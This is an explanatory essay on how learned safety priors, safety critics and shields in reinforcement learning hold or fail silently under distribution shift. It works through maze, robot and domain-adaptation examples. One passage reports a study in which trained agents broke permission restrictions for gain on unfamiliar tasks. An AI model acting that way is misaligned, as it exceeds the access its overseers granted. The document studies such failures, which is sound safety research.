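# Learned safety priors under distribution shift: when they hold and when they fail without warning

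## What a learned safety prior is and what makes its failure silent

A learned safety prior is knowledge of what to avoid that a system acquires in one family of environments and carries into another. For example, a delivery robot that has spent months in one office building has learned, from bumping into walls, which moves from which positions end in a collision. When its owners move it to a second building, much of what it learned still helps, because walls are solid there too. But where the first building had a clear corridor, the second may have a glass partition, and the robot will drive at it at full speed because nothing in its training marked that move as dangerous. If the robot clips the glass and still reaches the right desk, the delivery is logged as a success.

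Most work on learned safety priors comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A system that starts from nothing has to do dangerous things to find out that they are dangerous, so it is appealing to let it do that once, in a setting where mistakes do little harm, and reuse what it learns. Reuse is sound only to the extent that the new setting resembles the old one in the ways that matter for safety.

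### The forms a safety prior takes

*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "safety prior" for a value function Q(s, a), which scores each action a in each state s. An ordinary value function scores an action by the reward expected to follow, but this one uses penalties for actions that turned out badly across earlier tasks, such as walking into a wall, which is bad whatever the destination. When the system is about to try an action that scores below the average for that state, it usually picks another one.

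A safety critic has a more direct meaning: it estimates the probability that an action leads to a violation. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it through an incident label I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure (the robot has fallen, the hand has dropped the object) and 0 otherwise:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Repeated updates spread the risk score from a failure back to the earlier states and actions that led to it. With γ = 0.9, an action that is certain to end in a fall three steps later gets 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot may then choose only actions that score below a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic where failures are tolerable, for instance in simulation, and keep it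 as a constraint while the robot learns a new task. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses this kind of critic on a physical robot arm, and a recovery policy takes over from the task policy when the critic predicts too much risk. A runtime component that blocks or penalises actions in this way is called a shield.

Some methods instead learn a cost signal, which marks unwanted behaviour separately from the reward. Girstl and Mattick (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, note that current methods of this type are hard to adapt when obstacles move or the domain changes.

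A prior can also be a classifier. The robot planner in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) uses a learned model to pick which of 93 candidate safety rules apply to the current scene. In language models, the classifier is often a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Researchers usually fit a probe once and then freeze it, which makes it a prior in the sense used here. Frozen probes sometimes keep working under distribution shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes one that detects when a model has attached a fact to the wrong entity, which is not a safety task. On all six models tested, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence under new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interfering material. When two of these shifts were combined, it kept the advantage on five of the six models.

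The last form has no separate part that can be examined. Training can give a language model a disposition, such as staying within its permissions, that developers hope will carry over to other kinds of work. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measured one such transfer. A policy with safety training on one type of task committed no violations in 48 attempts at that type of task under restricted permission. On a different type of task, it broke the restriction for gain in 27.4% of 62 runs, compared with 45.2% for a policy trained only to do the work. The disposition transferred in part, but nobody could have predicted the violation rate on the second type of task from the perfect score on the first.

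These are called priors only because they were learned earlier, not in the Bayesian sense. A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution over something unknown, held before the data come in, and Bayes' rule fixes how each observation revises it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses the word that way, for a distribution over hidden quantities such as friction or gravity. A safety prior has no such built-in rule, so when data from the new building contradict it, it changes only if somebody keeps training it. It also usually returns a single number, so a predicted risk of 0.02 looks the same whether it is based on ten thousand similar cases or none. Shithil and Liu try to fix this by adding a Bayesian element. Their critic outputs a distribution over its risk estimate, and the recovery policy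 also steps in when that distribution is too wide.

### Source, target and the kinds of shift

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses "environment" to mean everything external to the robot, including obstacles, gusts of wind and the object it has to grasp. It assumes that the training environments are drawn independently from a single distribution over environments. Similarly, an environment family is a set of environments drawn from one distribution, like one hospital's patients or one building's layouts. The source is the family where the system learned the prior, and the target is the family where the system uses it.

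A new environment can belong to the same family as the training environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of Procgen, a benchmark of computer-generated game levels, in which a system trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range that the same generator can produce. A robot that trained in simulation and now rolls across a real floor, by contrast, has left its training family altogether. Both systems could be described as working in environments they had never seen, but only the robot's success would be evidence about distribution shift, which is any difference between the source and target distributions of inputs, dynamics or correct labels.

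The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. Formally, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). If the first building has no glass partitions, then camera images of glass partitions lie outside the source's support. Chen and Xia show that the source distribution determines the correct label only where it puts some probability. Outside the support, the "source label" can be anything, so there is no definite answer to whether the label has changed between source and target. The prior will still produce a score for the glass, but that score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. One response is to rely less on the prior wherever support is thin. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*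 (2026) does this with a second model that estimates whether a state resembles the demonstrations, and makes the critic pessimistic where it does not. That second model may also be badly calibrated far from the data.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose the robot's prior misses 1% of dangerous moves in wide corridors and 10% in narrow ones. In the first building, 10% of dangerous moves occur in narrow corridors, so the prior misses 1.9% overall. In the second building, 60% do, and it misses 6.4%. The overall miss rate rises even though the rate in each kind of corridor is unchanged. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes the same pattern in traffic-light control, where traffic volumes differ from those in the controller's training.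 The paper recommends more training data where possible.

Concept shift, in which the same input has a different correct label, is harder. A yellow strip on the floor marked a free path in the first building but marks a forklift lane in the second. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of documents that are no longer relevant to a reader's query, and points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this sort, since they originate outside anything the learner saw. These changes often come from an unrecorded variable, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives as the likely reason concept shift is common in tabular data. If the table had a column for whether forklifts operate in the building, the shift would become a covariate shift.

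When the dynamics change, the same action has different consequences. The second building has polished floors, so the robot needs more distance to brake. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) study a medical version in a simulator of diabetes treatment. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, and the system that recommends doses cannot observe the difference. Policies that stayed within their safety limits on the training patients frequently violated those limits on new patients.

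For a safety critic, a change of dynamics is a concept shift. The critic's input is a state and an action, and the correct label is whether a violation follows. Polishing the floor changes the label of "two metres from the wall, full speed" from safe to unsafe, although the state and action are the same as before. In the set-up of Srinivasan and colleagues, the source and target share an incident label, since a fallen robot counts as an incident in both, but their dynamics may differ. The critic learned which actions lead to incidents under the source dynamics, so its predictions may be wrong in the target.

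### Why misses and false alarms differ

A safety prior can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a safe action that the prior treats as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe action that it treats as safe. Karimpanal and colleagues define the "correctness" of a prior by the second error alone:

C = 1 − FN / (I − FP + FN)

I is the number of actions the prior marks as unsafe, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The denominator is the number of actions that really are unsafe, so C is the share of unsafe actions the prior identifies, or recall. C does not penalize false positives because, as Karimpanal and colleagues put it, their effect would be "to simply slow down learning". *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* also uses recall as its main safety measure, since a rule the planner fails to identify may leave a hazard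 in place.

The two errors also differ in how soon people notice them. A robot that refuses to go through a safe doorway fails to make its delivery, and someone complains that day. If the robot instead treats a dangerous move as safe, it continues its task. Most such moves may end well, and people discover the error only when one does not.

Shithil and Liu's measurements show that the alarms an operator sees can be misleading. One of their baselines was an ensemble of several critics that vote, tested on a task in which a robot arm plugs in a USB connector. Under the original conditions, the ensemble flagged 82% of unsafe runs and let 75% of safe runs pass. After the experimenters added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it flagged 43% of unsafe runs and let 85% of safe runs pass. If half of all runs are unsafe in both settings, alarms fall from about 54 to 29 per hundred runs,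 and a smaller share of safe runs is interrupted. An operator who sees only the interruptions would think the system had improved. This does not always happen. Shithil and Liu's own critic changed in the same direction on that task, but a simpler single-estimate critic caught fewer unsafe runs and also raised more false alarms, which an operator could have noticed.

The asymmetry also weakens where doing nothing is dangerous. In the diabetes simulator, a patient's blood sugar can be too low or too high, and if the shield wrongly blocks a dose of insulin, blood sugar may rise above the upper limit. In that case the shield has misclassified blocking, which is itself an action, as safe.

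### Silent failure

A safety prior fails silently when the violation rate rises and no monitored quantity reflects the rise. The violation rate is the probability, per step or per episode, that the system does something unsafe. People usually monitor reward, task success, the model's confidence and its validation score on source data, and each can look normal for a different reason.

Many designs deliberately track safety in a cost signal separate from the reward, so the reward can hold steady when the cost changes. If nobody measures the cost in the target environment, the change can go unnoticed. Task success is no better a guide to safety. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ability to carry out a new task often generalises where the ability to do it safely does not.

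Even a system's confidence may not fall in unfamiliar surroundings, where one would hope for it to be unsure. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) identifies a blind spot in the standard measure of confidence, the highest probability that an image classifier assigns to any class. This probability responds to changes in the image's internal features only along certain directions, so a small shift along other directions barely changes it. Many deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, including confident errors.

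The validation score on source data is the weakest of the four. It is computed on data from the first building, so nothing that happens in the second can change it. Scoring the model on target data requires correct labels for that data, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that these are often missing or late. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) says that machine learning systems in general "tend to fail silently" where well-designed software would issue a warning. Teams can use two-sample statistical tests to detect changes in the inputs, but a detected shift does not by itself show whether the model has got worse.

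*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a failure as silent when every measurement in use returns a value indistinguishable from its normal range. The blindness is "incidental" if the failure would show up once every measurement that the system's observable signals allow was included, and "structural" if it still would not. Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly verifiable incidents as silent, but the sample is small and leaves out every failure that never came to light, so the figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are. The distinction between structural and incidental blindness is more useful than the count, and with one addition it gives three cases.

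In the first case no signal existed. The robot's depth sensor does not detect clean glass, so its readings in front of the partition are identical to those in front of an open corridor, and no analysis of them can separate the two. The remedy is a different sensor, or a person who walks the building beforehand. Whether a failure belongs to this case depends on what information counts as available. Bajaj calls a bug in a widely used training library structural because no measurement taken during training would have exposed it, yet a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. It is sensible to count only what the deployed system records or could record with its existing equipment, not information that someone could have obtained from outside.

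In the second case, a signal existed but nobody monitored it. The robot's motor current jumps each time the robot brushes against the glass, but no one reads the log file that records the current. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Anyone could have computed the diversity. Such failures take little effort to prevent in principle, though usually someone has to know beforehand which of the many quantities that could be logged will matter.

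Bajaj's scheme has no place for the third case, in which people saw a signal and ignored it. For example, the contact alarm goes off and the staff blame a sensitive bumper. This failure is not strictly silent, because a monitored quantity changed. It belongs with the other two because an alarm that nobody acts on does not make the people in the corridor safer, and because the three are easily confused in accounts written after an accident. Staff often have a decent reason for ignoring the alarm. Rabanser and colleagues point out that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the shifts are harmless, so a team that stopped the robot at every warning would seldom run it. The team needs a rule here rather than another sensor. The rule should be fixed before deployment and specify which warnings stop the robot and who has the authority to restart it.

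## How a prior is learned from past tasks and how it fails in a changed layout

When an agent has learned routes to four different desks in one building, those routes together contain information about which moves are bad whatever the destination. Karimpanal and colleagues developed a method that extracts this information from a few tasks the agent has already solved in the same surroundings, without a list of forbidden moves.

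### From solved tasks to a veto

The main example is a maze of 21 by 24 cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Bumping into an obstacle leaves it in the same cell with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives 1, and any other move gives −0.1. The agent first learns four tasks that differ only in where the goal is. For each task i, it learns an optimal value function Qᵢ*(s, a), the discounted reward it can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

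The method then scores how undesirable each action is in each task, by comparing it with the best action available in that state:

wᵢ(s, a) = | (Qᵢ*(s, a) − max Qᵢ*(s, ·)) / max Qᵢ*(s, ·) |

Suppose the best move from some cell has a value of 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. Bumping into a wall gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it was, so the bump has a value of −1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.24. This is 1.04 below the value of the best move, and dividing that gap by 0.8 gives a score of 1.3. A step directly away from the goal is a smaller mistake, with a score of about 0.34.

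Next, the method keeps only actions that score badly across all the tasks. A step away from one goal is often a step towards another, whereas a wall is in the way in every task. The method multiplies the mean of an action's four scores by their normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread after a softmax turns them into proportions that add up to 1. It keeps the action if the product exceeds a threshold t, which was 0.35 in the maze. An action that scores 0.5 in all four tasks gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the method keeps it. An action that scores 1 in one task and 0 in the other three gets 0.25 × 0.92, or about 0.23, so the method drops it.

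The prior needs a penalty for each action that stays, and the method recovers one from the Q-functions. The optimal value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, so the reward is the difference between the two:

r = Q*(s, a) − γ · max Q*(s′, ·)

For the wall, this gives −0.24 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −1, the original penalty. To get the pseudo-reward, the method averages these inferred rewards over the four tasks, giving more weight to tasks in which the action scored worse, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. Actions that did not pass the threshold get a pseudo-reward of 0. Ordinary Q-learning on the pseudo-rewards produces the prior, Q_P. This learning can run in the background while the agent learns a fifth task, since it uses the same moves.

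Finally, the method uses the prior to filter exploratory actions. If the agent is about to try an action whose Q_P is below the average for that state, the method rejects it with probability ρ and draws random actions until one has a Q_P at or above that average. Karimpanal and colleagues set ρ to 0.95. A value of 1 would stop the agent from ever trying some actions, and Q-learning needs to try every action to converge.

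In the maze, most of the actions the procedure singled out were collisions, and agents with the prior hit fewer obstacles while learning a new task than agents using the same algorithms without it. The prior also helped in Safety Gym, a benchmark where a simulated robot must avoid hazard zones. A competing method with direct access to the constraint was much safer there, but it learned the task poorly.

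### What a wrong prior costs

How much the veto helps depends on the prior's correctness C, the share of truly unsafe actions that it identifies. Karimpanal and colleagues derive the relation for a single state with |A| actions, of which U are unsafe. An agent without a prior explores with probability ε and picks uniformly, so it takes an unsafe exploratory action with probability

p₀ = ε · U / |A|

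With the prior, the veto is active with probability ρ. The agent then picks uniformly among the |A| − U actions that the prior leaves open, and on average U(1 − C) of those are unsafe actions that the prior missed. With probability 1 − ρ it explores as before:

p₁ = ε · [ρ · U(1 − C) / (|A| − U) + (1 − ρ) · U / |A|]

Dividing p₁ by p₀ cancels ε and U:

p₁ / p₀ = ρ · |A|(1 − C) / (|A| − U) + 1 − ρ = 1 − ρ(|A|C − U) / (|A| − U)

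In a state with four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ = 0.95, a perfect prior (C = 1) multiplies unsafe exploration by 0.05, because the agent takes the unsafe action only when it bypasses the veto. Averaged over many such states, the factor is about 0.68 at C = 0.5. At C = 0.25 it is exactly 1, and the prior does no better than one that marks an action at random. At C = 0 it is about 1.32, so a badly outdated prior causes more unsafe exploration than having no prior.

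In this derivation, a prior that catches no unsafe moves does harm because it is assumed to always mark exactly U actions. If it misses the one unsafe move, it must have blocked a safe one, so the agent chooses among three moves, one of them unsafe, instead of among four. A prior that marked nothing would leave the factor at 1.

By the same reasoning, the harm can be larger than the theorem suggests. If the delivery robot's old corridor had walls to the left and right, and the same position in the new building is an open hall with a glass partition straight ahead, the old prior blocks left and right, which are now safe, and permits forward and back. Half of the remaining moves hit the glass, and the factor rises to 1.95. The only effect Karimpanal and colleagues attribute to false positives is slower learning, but false positives can also make the agent more likely to hit a hazard that the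 prior misses.

Computing C for a new building requires a list of the unsafe moves there, and anyone who had that list could use it instead of the prior. The theorem shows how the damage grows as a prior goes out of date, but an operator cannot use it to decide whether to switch the prior off. In principle, the agent could estimate C on site from the 5% of exploratory moves that bypass the veto, but each unsafe move in that sample would be a collision.

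False positives can also stop an agent from achieving anything. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested the prior in three small gridworld mazes with lava, where the only reward is at the goal. The agent with the prior rarely stepped into lava, but it earned no reward because it stayed in the safe region around its starting point. Doan and colleagues attribute this to the prior's rule of forbidding actions with below-average scores. Unless all the actions in a state have equal scores, at least one is below average, so the prior forbids something even where nothing is dangerous.

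The 2019 maze experiment probably avoided this problem for two reasons. First, it used a lookup table. Once the table is fully learned, an open cell's four scores are all exactly zero, so none is below average. A neural network, which the lava mazes required, almost never outputs exact ties. Second, episodes began in random cells, so the agent could not get stuck around a single starting point.

Doan and colleagues added a check on the current state. A second network compresses the image of the maze into a short code and is trained to keep the codes for safe and unsafe states far apart. The veto applies only when the current code is close to stored codes of unsafe states. With this check, the agent reached the goal. It committed more violations than with the original prior but far fewer than agents with no safety mechanism. The results come from three random seeds and varied widely in two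 of the mazes.

### The altered mazes

So far only the goal has moved. Karimpanal and colleagues also changed the maze layout in four ways. In three versions they added or removed obstacles, and in the fourth they moved most of the obstacles two cells up and two to the right. For each version they learned a new prior twice, once from scratch and once starting from the old prior. The old prior gave a clear head start in the first three layouts but made the initial error slightly larger in the fourth. They conclude that the prior is "transferable to some extent" but not in general.

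Because the prior is a table indexed by coordinates, it can be wrong in the fourth layout even though most walls have kept their shapes and a person might find this layout the most familiar. An entry records that moving up from one particular cell is bad. When the wall moves two cells away, that entry warns against a move that is now free, and the cell now beneath the wall has no warning. The shift would hardly have mattered if the prior's input had been the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction. Whether a prior transfers depends on how it represents the state as well as on how much the world has changed.

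Another limitation of the test is that it measured learning error, not collisions, so it could miss a silent failure. It used the temporal-difference error, which is the amount by which a value in the table disagrees with the pseudo-reward and the values that follow it. A low starting error means that most of the old entries still fit. But the maze has about 2,000 state-action pairs, and a single new partition changes only a few of them. The average error would barely move, even though an agent whose route crosses the partition could hit it on every trip. The three favourable results are therefore evidence that the old prior is a good starting point for further learning, but not that it is safe to rely on before that learning.

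In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five-by-five grids, each with one lava cell and one goal, then counted accidents when the agents had one attempt at each of a set of new layouts. Agents that performed perfectly on the training layouts still walked into lava on the new ones, and a standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 layouts. The agents failed because they had seen too few layouts, not because of distribution shift as defined here, since the new layouts came from the same distribution as the training layouts.

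A blocker trained to predict which moves end in lava reduced accidents. With more than 100 training layouts, however, the agent solved fewer new layouts with the blocker than without it, possibly because the blocker raised too many false alarms. Averaging nine independently trained networks also reduced accidents.

In CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, Kenton and colleagues found that averaging several agents did not significantly reduce accidents. They suspect timing is the reason. In the gridworld, the accident happens one step after the bad move, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it cannot correct its course in mid-air. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement among their value functions helped predict an accident one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less after training on more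 levels.

### A safety critic when the physics change

SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, accounts for delayed accidents by using a safety critic that estimates the probability of a failure at any later step. The agent samples several candidate actions and discards those whose predicted risk is above a threshold. If all of them are above it, the agent takes the least risky one.

The critic's threshold and discount determine how many steps before a fall it can block an action. The default threshold was 0.1 and the default discount 0.7. An action that makes a fall certain six steps later scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the critic blocks it. If the fall is seven steps away, the score is about 0.08 and the action passes. A robot that suddenly needs a longer distance to brake could exceed this limit even if its critic has learned its task perfectly.

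Srinivasan and colleagues tested transfer on a simulated four-legged robot. It first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then learned a changed task with the critic in place. In one version, the target speed rose to 0.4 metres per second. The robot fell about 5% of the time while learning, and about three times as often without the critic. In the other version, foot friction rose by 25%, and the method still worked. This result is encouraging, but the change was modest and in only one direction. More grip may well make slipping less likely, so a slicker floor would have been a harder test.

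They also prove that, under certain assumptions, every policy the agent tries in the new task keeps its discounted failure probability below the threshold. Two of the assumptions are that the critic's estimates are exactly right and that its training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. They make these assumptions for the analysis but not for the experiments. Even if both hold, the critic predicts failures under the source task's dynamics, so the proof applies much better to a new goal or target speed than to new friction.

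Constraints inferred by watching an expert behave safely share SQRL's dependence on dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system learning such constraints recovers the set of states from which failure has become inevitable, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube. This set is larger than the failure set one would hope to learn, which contains only the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as the car touching a tree. An expert who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable, so safe demonstrations alone cannot separate the two sets.

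The difference matters when the constraint is applied to a system with different dynamics. On an icy road, the tree stays in the same place, but the zone in which a crash is unavoidable grows because the car needs more room to stop. Qadri and colleagues conclude that one cannot naively transfer such a constraint between systems with different dynamics. The old constraint would be too cautious on a road with more grip, which people would notice, but on ice it would mark some states as safe even though a crash was already unavoidable.

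### What a proof of safe transfer requires

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, prove outright that a policy that is safe in the source is safe in the target. Their prior is a whole policy, the "guide", which learns to explore in a controlled environment where it observes safety costs but no task reward. A map Ξ translates each target state into a source state, usually by dropping details, so that the guide can act in the target. The actions must be the same in both settings, and the source's limit on expected cost must be no looser than the target's. The main condition concerns the map. If two target states s and s′ translate to the same source state, then

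Q_c(s, a) = Q_c(s′, a) for every action a and every policy

where Q_c is the expected discounted safety cost. In other words, the map may drop only details that make no difference to safety. It follows that the guide has the same expected cost in the target as in the source. That cost is below the source's limit, and hence below the target's.

The proof is short because the condition contains most of the conclusion. Checking the condition requires knowing the expected safety costs in the target, which the theorem is supposed to provide. This is clear in the appendix, which constructs the source by taking weighted averages of the target's transitions and costs. A carpeted laboratory is not an average of offices with polished floors, so the theorem does not cover moving a robot from the laboratory to the offices.

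Read literally, the condition excludes the case it was designed for. Two target states may differ only in where the goal is, a detail the map should drop. A policy that drives straight at the goal may cross a hazard in one state and not in the other, so the two expected costs differ, which violates the condition. The proof uses the condition only for policies that ignore the dropped details, so it can be repaired by restricting the condition to those policies. The repaired result is sound for new goals in an unchanged world.

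The Safety Gym experiments are of that kind. The guide learned without goals, and then a second policy, the "student", learned to reach them. In the more successful version, the student acted until its first unsafe contact, and then the guide took over for the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues report that this version satisfied the safety constraint throughout learning in all three environments. The constraint limits the expected cost per episode, so it allows some unsafe contacts. They caution that the source may offer no useful safety information if the cost function or the distribution of trajectories changes.

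Other work on transfer also keeps the physics fixed. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes the same transition function in source and target, and derives a bound that loosens as the tasks' rewards and constraints grow apart. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) transferred a learned representation of safety from a button-pressing task in Safety Gym to a goal-reaching task in the same suite. Even with the representation frozen, the new agent met its constraint sooner than one trained from scratch.

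### Allowing for a mismatch in advance

A newer approach assumes a known limit on how much source and target differ, rather than requiring them to match. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simulator and a bound u on the difference between its predictions and reality. It treats every model of the dynamics within that bound as plausible, and its prior is a cautious policy that must satisfy the safety limit under all of them.

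In the real environment, the agent follows a more ambitious policy and keeps a running total of the safety cost. Before each action, it adds to this total a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, the agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 3.5, but an estimate of 4.2 triggers the switch. As the agent collects data, the model's uncertainty shrinks, the estimates become less pessimistic, and the cautious policy takes over less often.

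Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its safety limit in every episode of learning. They gave the prior the wrong dynamics in five simulated tasks, and the agent stayed within the limit in all of them. They also ran the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from and stayed within the limit throughout.

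The guarantee holds only if the true dynamics lie within the bound, so the proof no longer applies if the real floor is more slippery than u allows. Still, u is easier to work with than C, because an engineer can measure friction on a few floors, add a margin and justify the result before the robot moves, whereas C requires a list of hazards that nobody has found yet. However, the cautious policy must be safe under every plausible model, and if the margin is too wide, there may be no safe policy that does anything useful. In practice, the method also estimates its uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their tasks, but in CoinRun a similar signal grew weaker the further ahead it had to predict.

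A change in the dynamics can also stay hidden because the agent's current behaviour never exposes it. A robot whose usual route avoids the polished part of the floor collects no data about it, so its records look normal until a new delivery takes it there. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) addresses this situation with a method that first locates the hidden change and then uses a small number of test actions to probe it, before the next task is known. Once the tasks are known, the method decides for each one whether to deploy the agent or abstain.

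## Bounds on violations in a new environment

Wendl and colleagues' guarantee depends on an engineer knowing in advance how far the real dynamics can differ from the simulator's. In domain adaptation theory, which deals with changes between training data (the source) and later data (the target), researchers try to derive a guarantee from the data instead. Their bounds limit a classifier's error on the target using its error on the source and a measure of how much the two differ.

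We can apply these bounds to a safety prior by treating it as a classifier h that labels each input, such as a state together with a proposed action, as safe or unsafe. Its source error ε_S(h) is the probability that it mislabels a source input, and its target error ε_T(h) is the same probability for a target input. If a shield substitutes a safe action whenever the prior labels the proposed one unsafe, violations can come only from unsafe actions that the prior labels safe, so the violation rate per step is at most ε_T(h).

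### The target error bound

The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the class of rules that the learner can choose from, for instance all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain shape. For every rule h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The middle term contains a divergence between the source S and the target T. It compares how often two rules disagree in each:

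d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |, over all pairs h, h′ in H

Suppose one rule marks a move at full speed as unsafe within one metre of a wall, and another marks it as unsafe within two metres. The rules disagree about full-speed moves that start between one and two metres from a wall. If these make up 5% of moves in the first building and 20% in the second, the gap is 15 percentage points. If no other pair of rules has a larger gap, the divergence is 0.30 and adds 15 percentage points to the bound.

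The last term, the joint error λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H can reach, and h* is the rule that reaches it. The joint error is small when one rule works well in both settings.

The proof takes three steps. If h labels a target input wrongly, then either h* labels it wrongly too or the two rules disagree about it:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)

The two rules may disagree more often in the target than in the source, but by the definition of the divergence the difference is at most half of d_HΔH:

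P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T)

Finally, whenever two rules disagree about a source input, one of them is wrong:

P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ.

The factor of ½ varies between texts. In the 2010 paper, the divergence runs from 0 to 2 and half of it enters the bound. The numbers below follow that convention. Feng and Tian's lecture slides (*Lecture 2*, 2024) leave the 2 out of the definition and the ½ out of the bound, which gives the same bound. The original version, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, keeps the 2 but adds the whole divergence, so its bound is looser. It also defines the divergence over single rules, although its proof compares pairs.

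Since ε counts false alarms as well as misses, the bound can be large for a cautious prior that rarely misses. If the prior misses 0.1% of inputs and raises false alarms on another 5%, the bound starts at 5.1%. The same three steps also work for misses alone. If h misses an unsafe target input, h* either misses it too or flags it. The first term is then the source miss rate, the divergence covers only disagreements in which another rule flags an input and h does not, and λ becomes the target misses of h* plus its source false alarms. A source violation rate can therefore replace the source error.

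### What each term requires

Estimating the source term requires labelled source data, which developers usually have, although they need a lot of it when violations are rare. If a robot completes n independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

The divergence needs no labels at all, only inputs from both settings. However, an estimate from m inputs of each kind carries a sampling correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of ½ d_HΔH exceeds the estimate by no more than

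4 · √( (2D · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using linear classifiers for which D was 1,601 and up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With those numbers the correction is about 900%, for a quantity that cannot exceed 100%. Reducing it to 1% would take roughly 12 billion reviews of each type. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and they used it only to predict how the error would change. Those predictions were fairly accurate, since training on more distant product types gave a higher error.

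Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of them to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews, because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. This may be a poor assumption for safety, because concept shift enters the bound through λ. Suppose the yellow floor strips, whose meaning differs between the two buildings, make up 2% of inputs in both. Any rule that takes only the strip as input is wrong about it in one building or the other, so λ is at least 2%.

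A richer class H can lower λ, since it is more likely to contain a rule that works in both buildings. But it also contains more pairs of rules, which can only raise the divergence. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with mixed source and target points that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one mostly can. The divergence between the same two datasets is therefore small for the linear class and large for the nonlinear one.

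### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Checking every pair of rules is impossible for most classes, so practitioners train a domain classifier g, which tries to tell whether an input comes from the source or the target. On equal numbers of each, its error is

err = ½ · [ P_S(g answers "target") + P_T(g answers "source") ]

Rearranging gives

P_T(g answers "target") − P_S(g answers "target") = 1 − 2 · err

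The left-hand side is a difference between how often one set of inputs occurs in the target and in the source, which is what the divergence measures. Doubling it gives the proxy distance:

d = 2 · (1 − 2 · err)

The distance is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance (50% error) and 2 when it makes no errors.

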